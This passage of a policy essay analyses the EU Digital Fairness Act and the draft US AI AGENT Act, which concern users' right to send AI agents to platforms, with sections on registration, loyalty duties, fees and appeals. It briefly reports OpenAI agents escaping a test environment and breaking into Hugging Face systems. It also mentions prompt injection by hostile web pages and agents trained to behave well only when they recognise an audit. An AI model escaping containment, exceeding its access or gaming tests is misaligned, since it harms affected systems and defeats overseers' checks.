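### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The EU could adopt the principle in its Digital Fairness Act, a new consumer law. The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced the proposal, which covers AI agents, on 11 November 2026.

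Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that businesses using AI agents to conclude contracts would have to let consumers adjust how the agent chooses. At first use, the business would have to ask whether the consumer wants to confirm every contract, accept whatever the agent selects, or confirm only some contracts, based on criteria such as a maximum price. The tenant could let the agent buy anything under £100 without asking, and could change this setting at any time.

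These rules protect the tenant from an agent that buys too freely, but they don't help when a shop blocks the agent. Jones Day's account mentions no duty for the shop to admit one.

The tenant might instead rely on the proposal's general ban on deceptive design. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 prohibits online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The argument would probably fail because a shop that openly refuses agents deceives nobody. The ban would help more by removing some of the chores that make people want an agent. For example, National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package* lists making it harder to cancel than to sign up among the practices the proposal targets.

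The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so either could propose adding a no-barrier rule. If they put it among the digital fairness duties, any breach would automatically count as an unfair practice. The Commission could fine a large company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if the breach harmed consumers across most of the EU. The act would apply 12 months after it entered into force. It would cover only traders, so it would not help the tenant dealing with the local council.

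### How far the AI AGENT Act has got

Senator Mark Warner has pursued this idea since 2019, when he first introduced the ACCESS Act. The bill would have let people choose a trusted third party to manage their privacy and account settings on social media, but Congress never passed it. On 29 June 2026, he published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act and asked for comments (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026).

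Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, one of several AI bills his office announced in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The U.S. Senate record lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reviewed it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so a senator will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

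The introduced bill has the same title and length (25 pages) as the June draft and refers to the same statutes. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) repeats the aims that Warner's office gave in June and calls the agent's main obligation a "duty of loyalty". Davis Wright Tremaine also describes S. 5051 as having the same main parts. The two versions therefore probably differ little, though their wording may not be identical. The details below come from the June draft.

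### Whom the right would bind

The U.S. Senate draft would give each user of a large online platform the right to choose one or more "custodial user agents". This is the draft's term for software that a user has expressly authorised and whose access is documented, limited in scope and revocable. The agent could manage the user's purchases, posts, account settings and other online interactions "on the same terms as a user", with no more access than the user has.

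The draft defines a platform as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It covers communications, retail and information services, and it names social media, personal finance and AI services. Amazon would qualify, and Chase, with more than 80 million consumer customers, probably would too, but a local shop or credit union would not. Because one month is enough, a retailer that passes 50 million only in December would have to admit agents throughout the following year.

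The bill would require large platforms to maintain a separate interface for agents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address agents that control the user's own browser. Platforms could presumably keep blocking browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet, so the Ninth Circuit's August ruling would still matter for those agents. The tenant would gain a dependable way to use an agent but might have to give up browser agents, which platforms find hard to detect.

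The timetable needs revision because platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days of the act's passage, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify the technical standards. The act also might not take effect for a year.

### Registration and loyalty

An agent's supplier would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could use the interface. Warner's office says in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* that this is meant to keep out malicious apps posing as helpful ones, like the one Cambridge Analytica used. The FTC could let suppliers register by vouching for themselves, and then the FTC or an approved certifier would have 180 days to evaluate them. The draft does not make clear whether an agent may work during the evaluation. If it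 may not, a new supplier might go out of business while waiting.

The draft treats people who run an agent for their own use as suppliers, so a tenant with an open-source agent on a home computer could register. The EU's licensing system for access to bank accounts has no equivalent provision for people who run their own agents.

The agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep a real-time record of its actions. It may use the user's data only for the delegated task, never for advertising or profiling. Users cannot waive these duties, even by explicit consent.

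Warner's office would let agent suppliers earn commissions through affiliate links, which pay them for sending buyers to a shop, if the agent still puts the user's interests first. Suppose one shop sells a heater for $85 and pays the supplier $4, and another sells the same heater for $80 and pays nothing. The agent would have to choose the second shop unless the user had some reason to prefer the first.

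The duties sometimes conflict. If the tenant tells the agent to put all their savings into a speculative cryptocurrency, the agent must either risk causing foreseeable harm or depart from the tenant's directions. The tenant can't resolve this conflict by accepting the risk. A cautious supplier would probably make its agent refuse, so the agent might not do something that the tenant is allowed to do themselves.

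Enforcement would work better against widespread disloyalty than against a single case. The draft requires suppliers to take reasonable measures to keep their agents loyal and holds them responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. The FTC would count each affected user separately when setting fines, so a supplier that cheated a million users out of a dollar each could face a very large penalty. But a tenant cheated once by an agent could only complain to the FTC, because the draft creates no right to sue.

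Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill does not determine when an agent's act binds the user or who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The draft leaves part of this to a group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes. The gap is serious because banks have resisted earlier access rules partly because there were no clear rules on losses.

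### Fees and equal treatment

A platform could set reasonable limits on an agent's requests and charge for any beyond them. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Under a sensible limit, the platform would charge that agent but not one that checks once an hour.

Fees must be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and a supplier may ask the FTC to review them. Banks would probably cite risk to justify their fees, because the cost of a possible theft is much harder for an outsider to check than the cost of a server.

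A platform that connects its own agent to its services would have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent connection. If Alexa for Shopping can place an order in one step, Amazon could not make the tenant's agent go through twelve pages and solve a puzzle. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, writes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that Amazon would also have to ensure that Alexa acted in the customer's interests rather than Amazon's.

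The draft also prohibits interface changes whose purpose or substantial effect is to unreasonably undermine agents' access. The ban is aimed at conduct like Facebook's site changes, which broke features of Friendly, a tool for filtering feeds.

### One refusal under the draft

Suppose the tenant lives in the US and sends an agent from a small, registered supplier to a retailer with 60 million customers. The retailer decides that the supplier stores login tokens unsafely and blocks the agent. The days below are invented, except for the 14-day period to fix the problem, which the draft puts in square brackets to show that it is provisional.

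| Day | What happens | Can the agent order? |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | The retailer files its security standards with the FTC, which publishes them | Yes |
| 1 | The retailer blocks the agent, reports its grounds to the FTC and sends the supplier its reasons | No |
| 10 | The supplier changes how it stores tokens and sends proof, but the retailer is not satisfied | No |
| 14 | The period for fixing the problem ends | No |
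| 15 | The supplier appeals to the FTC | No |
| No deadline | The FTC decides | Only if the FTC grants access |

The draft expressly lets the retailer deny the agent access during the 14 days until the supplier shows that it meets the standards, and provides no temporary access during an appeal. The agent can therefore stay blocked throughout, and a tenant who needs a heater in January could still be waiting in spring.

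The appeal also favours the retailer. The FTC may grant access if the refusal was "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported by the information submitted" by the retailer. Because that test is mainly about the retailer's information, it is unclear whether the supplier's proof that it has fixed the problem would count. The retailer doesn't have to tell the tenant anything, so the tenant would have to find the public version of the report, which omits sensitive business information.

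Retailers need the power to block an agent at once if, for example, it is leaking passwords, because waiting for a regulator would expose more customers. But most failures to meet a standard are less urgent, and the draft allows immediate blocks for those too. It could limit immediate blocks to dangers the platform can describe, and otherwise let the agent keep working with a low spending cap and the tenant's confirmation of each order. It could also give the FTC a deadline. State laws on powers of attorney already put the deadline on the bank, which is the party that can end the delay.

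### Other ways to secure access

| Approach | Must a retailer or bank admit the agent? | Must the council? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-barrier principle | Unless it has a good reason to refuse | No | It has no legal force |
| AI AGENT Act | If it has over 50 million US customers | No | Access can stay blocked during an appeal |
| General right of access | Yes | If the law includes public bodies | One rule would cover very different risks |
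| Voluntary protocols | Only if it joins | Only if it joins | The institution can refuse |
| Competition law | Only if it is dominant, and not always then | Rarely | Cases take years |
| Publicly funded agents | No | Only if the funding law requires it | An agent still needs access |
| Contract | Only if it agrees | Only if it agrees | The tenant has no bargaining power |

A general right of access would let people send an agent to any institution they can already deal with online, both to read their data and to act for them. The 2026 paper *Delegation Rights* develops standards for such access. Parts of this right exist in the EU, where the Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to give users, and companies they authorise, continuous access to the users' data. An agent with access only to data could advise a tenant on heaters but could not buy one. Extending the right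 to every institution would put a village shop under the same duty as a bank, so lawmakers would have to write many exceptions.

Voluntary protocols can be produced much faster than standards under the bill, which would take at least months. Meta and Sierra released the first full version of the Poppy protocol less than six weeks after announcing it. The two approaches can work together, because the draft directs NIST to use existing open protocols where it can. A law could also settle whether an institution may turn an agent away, since a protocol only settles how the agent connects.

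Competition law can force a dominant company to open a platform. In 2018 an Italian energy company asked Google to let its app for finding car-charging stations work on Android Auto, Google's system for car screens. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it about €102 million in 2021. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app could succeed without the platform. A dominant company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security, and it may charge a fair price for the work of providing access. That is a sensible balance, but the ruling came more than six years after the request. Smaller retailers and banks are rarely dominant, so this rule would rarely apply to them, even if many of them refused agents.

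The Digital Markets Act was supposed to avoid such delays by setting duties in advance. Goodman warns that the EU has still found its interoperability rules hard to enforce against Apple and Meta.

Governments could also pay for agents for people who can't afford good ones. At an assumed £3 a month each, agents for a million households would cost £36 million a year. This would narrow the gap between people with basic and expensive agents, but the bank could still block all of these agents. The agent would need protection from the government that paid for it, because the tenant wants it to argue with the council. Legal aid is a model for this, since the state pays independent lawyers who sometimes sue the state. A publicly funded agent should likewise answer to its user, and officials should not be able to end its funding because it wins too many appeals.

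Leaving access to contract lets companies try different policies, as Wells Fargo and Chase have done, and lets customers who care enough switch. It doesn't help people who can't switch, such as the tenant dealing with the council.

### Objections to a right of delegation

Companies that object on security grounds can point to a recent attack. In July, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the day Warner introduced his bill, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a later investigation found that about 700 agents carried out the attack.

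A registry would not have stopped those agents, because they did not ask for permission. Compulsory access could give attackers another way in, which is a more relevant worry. An interface connected to more than 50 million accounts would be a valuable target, and a hostile web page could still mislead a registered agent. But platforms already have to deal with agents that use customers' passwords, and a separate interface is safer than password sharing. The security objection is therefore a better argument for strict conditions than for a general right to refuse.

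Cost is a weaker objection for very large companies. If a platform with 50 million customers spent $25 million a year on its interface, that would be 50 cents per customer, with an extra charge for agents that used it heavily. A small shop could not spread the cost this way, which is a good reason to exempt it. The draft does not compensate platforms for lost advertising revenue, and it shouldn't, because customers never owed platforms their attention.

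The cost to users deserves more concern. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the limits on data use to push suppliers towards subscriptions and similar fees. Poorer users could then lose the free agents they rely on. Warner's office would allow advertising based on the current request rather than the user's history, which might keep some agents free. Such advertising would also give suppliers an incentive to let advertisers influence the agent, so the FTC would have to watch these agents closely.

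A company might also object to having to deal with another company's software, though American law has imposed a similar requirement before. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in its Carterfone decision that telephone companies had to let customers attach other firms' devices to the network. AT&T argued that such devices could harm the network and made customers rent a protective connector from it. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with a registration programme that let any device meeting technical standards connect directly. Goodman traces Warner's bill partly to this decision and to later rules that let people keep their telephone number when they changed company.

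The comparison supports a right of delegation, but AT&T was a regulated monopoly, while Amazon has competitors. The 50 million threshold measures a company's size, not whether its customers can go elsewhere. If a huge retailer refuses a tenant's agent, the tenant may lose $3 on a heater. A customer whose agent is refused by the only bank in a small town could lose much more, and the bill would not help them.

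The First Amendment makes it harder to extend a right to use an agent to social media. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court strongly signalled that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about which content to show. Goodman thinks the draft bill avoids the most serious First Amendment arguments by concentrating on commerce. That is true of an agent that buys heaters, but the bill also covers social media, and a platform would have a stronger First Amendment argument against an agent that tried to replace its feed.

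The registry could itself become a gatekeeper. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, and Goodman warns that the FTC is now more politicised. An administration that disliked a supplier could delay its registration or remove it from the registry, and every large platform could then refuse that supplier's agents.

The draft contains some protection, because the FTC may recognise several certifiers, none of which may get most of its revenue from one supplier or platform. But certification only creates a presumption that the agent meets its duties, so the FTC still controls the register. A safer system would register a certified agent automatically, make the FTC prove its case before removing it, and keep the agent registered during any appeal unless it was causing immediate harm.

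### Whether agents can be loyal

Goodman's most important criticism is that agents may be unable to meet the duties the bill gives them. The bill works only if agents can tell what their users want and users can tell what their agents are doing, and she thinks neither is true yet.

An agent can go wrong at any step, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. When several agents work together, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to one of them. People also want things that conflict. The tenant may want a heater that is cheap, quiet and made by a company that treats its workers well, without having decided how much each matters. If the agent picks a more expensive model from a shop that pays the agent's supplier, it may have misjudged the tenant's preferences or it may have been disloyal. Goodman warns that the two will be hard to tell apart.

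She adds that a model's explanation of its own reasoning is not yet a reliable record of why it acted. The draft requires a record only of what the agent did, which limits the damage to the bill. Ordinary software can log every page the agent opened and every order it placed.

A regulator can also look for disloyalty without reading an agent's reasoning. It could give an agent 1,000 requests for heaters when no shop pays commission, then repeat them when one shop does. If the agent chooses that shop 30% of the time in the first test and 45% in the second, commission is almost certainly affecting its choices. This would not prove that any particular tenant got bad advice, but it would reveal a pattern, and the draft holds suppliers responsible for patterns. Suppliers might train agents to behave well when they recognise a test, so the regulator should also check records of real purchases.

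Goodman argues that legal duties can come before the technology if public institutions can push suppliers to develop it, for instance by supporting independent auditing, so she does not conclude that the bill should wait for perfect agents. The duty of loyalty fits that approach best when it falls on the supplier, which can pay for testing and change the product. A duty of good judgement is harder to enforce, because even a prudent human assistant sometimes buys the wrong product.

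### What a law for public bodies would need

Warner's bill would not help the tenant deal with the council, or an American deal with a state benefits office. The draft defines a platform as a consumer-facing provider of communications, retail or information services, and it names no government service. It extends the FTC's enforcement powers to non-profits and telephone companies but not to public agencies. It mentions government mainly as a possible victim, in the clause about preventing harm from agents' fraud and mistakes.

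If a similar law for public bodies used the bill's threshold of 50 million customers, it would exclude almost every benefits office, even though people have the least choice there. It would make more sense to start with services that many people use and find difficult. Hundreds of councils could share one interface, as Britain's largest banks share a technical standard, so that small councils would not have to build their own.

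The bill's fees would also be a problem for people dealing with public offices. A supplier that pays for extra requests to a shop can pass on the cost or stop checking prices, but a tenant should not have to pay more because an objection to a benefits decision needed several documents. Public offices could instead limit the number of requests with caps per person and short forms. For confidential files, they would need a delegation credential that states whether the agent may read, write or submit. The tenant would still personally confirm any statement that only the tenant can vouch for.

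Someone other than the office would have to decide which agents may use the system. If a government could remove an agent that was good at winning benefits appeals, it could weaken its opponents without changing any benefits law. An independent body could certify agents, and a tribunal or ombudsman could hear complaints about refusals.

Such a law would also have to protect deadlines. If the tenant has 30 days to object to the council's decision and the council blocks the agent on day 28, even a successful appeal on day 60 would come too late. The council should record the objection as arriving on day 28 and give the tenant two weeks to confirm it by hand, by telephone or at a counter. The council could still block a dangerous agent at once, but the tenant would not lose the heating award because of the agent's fault.
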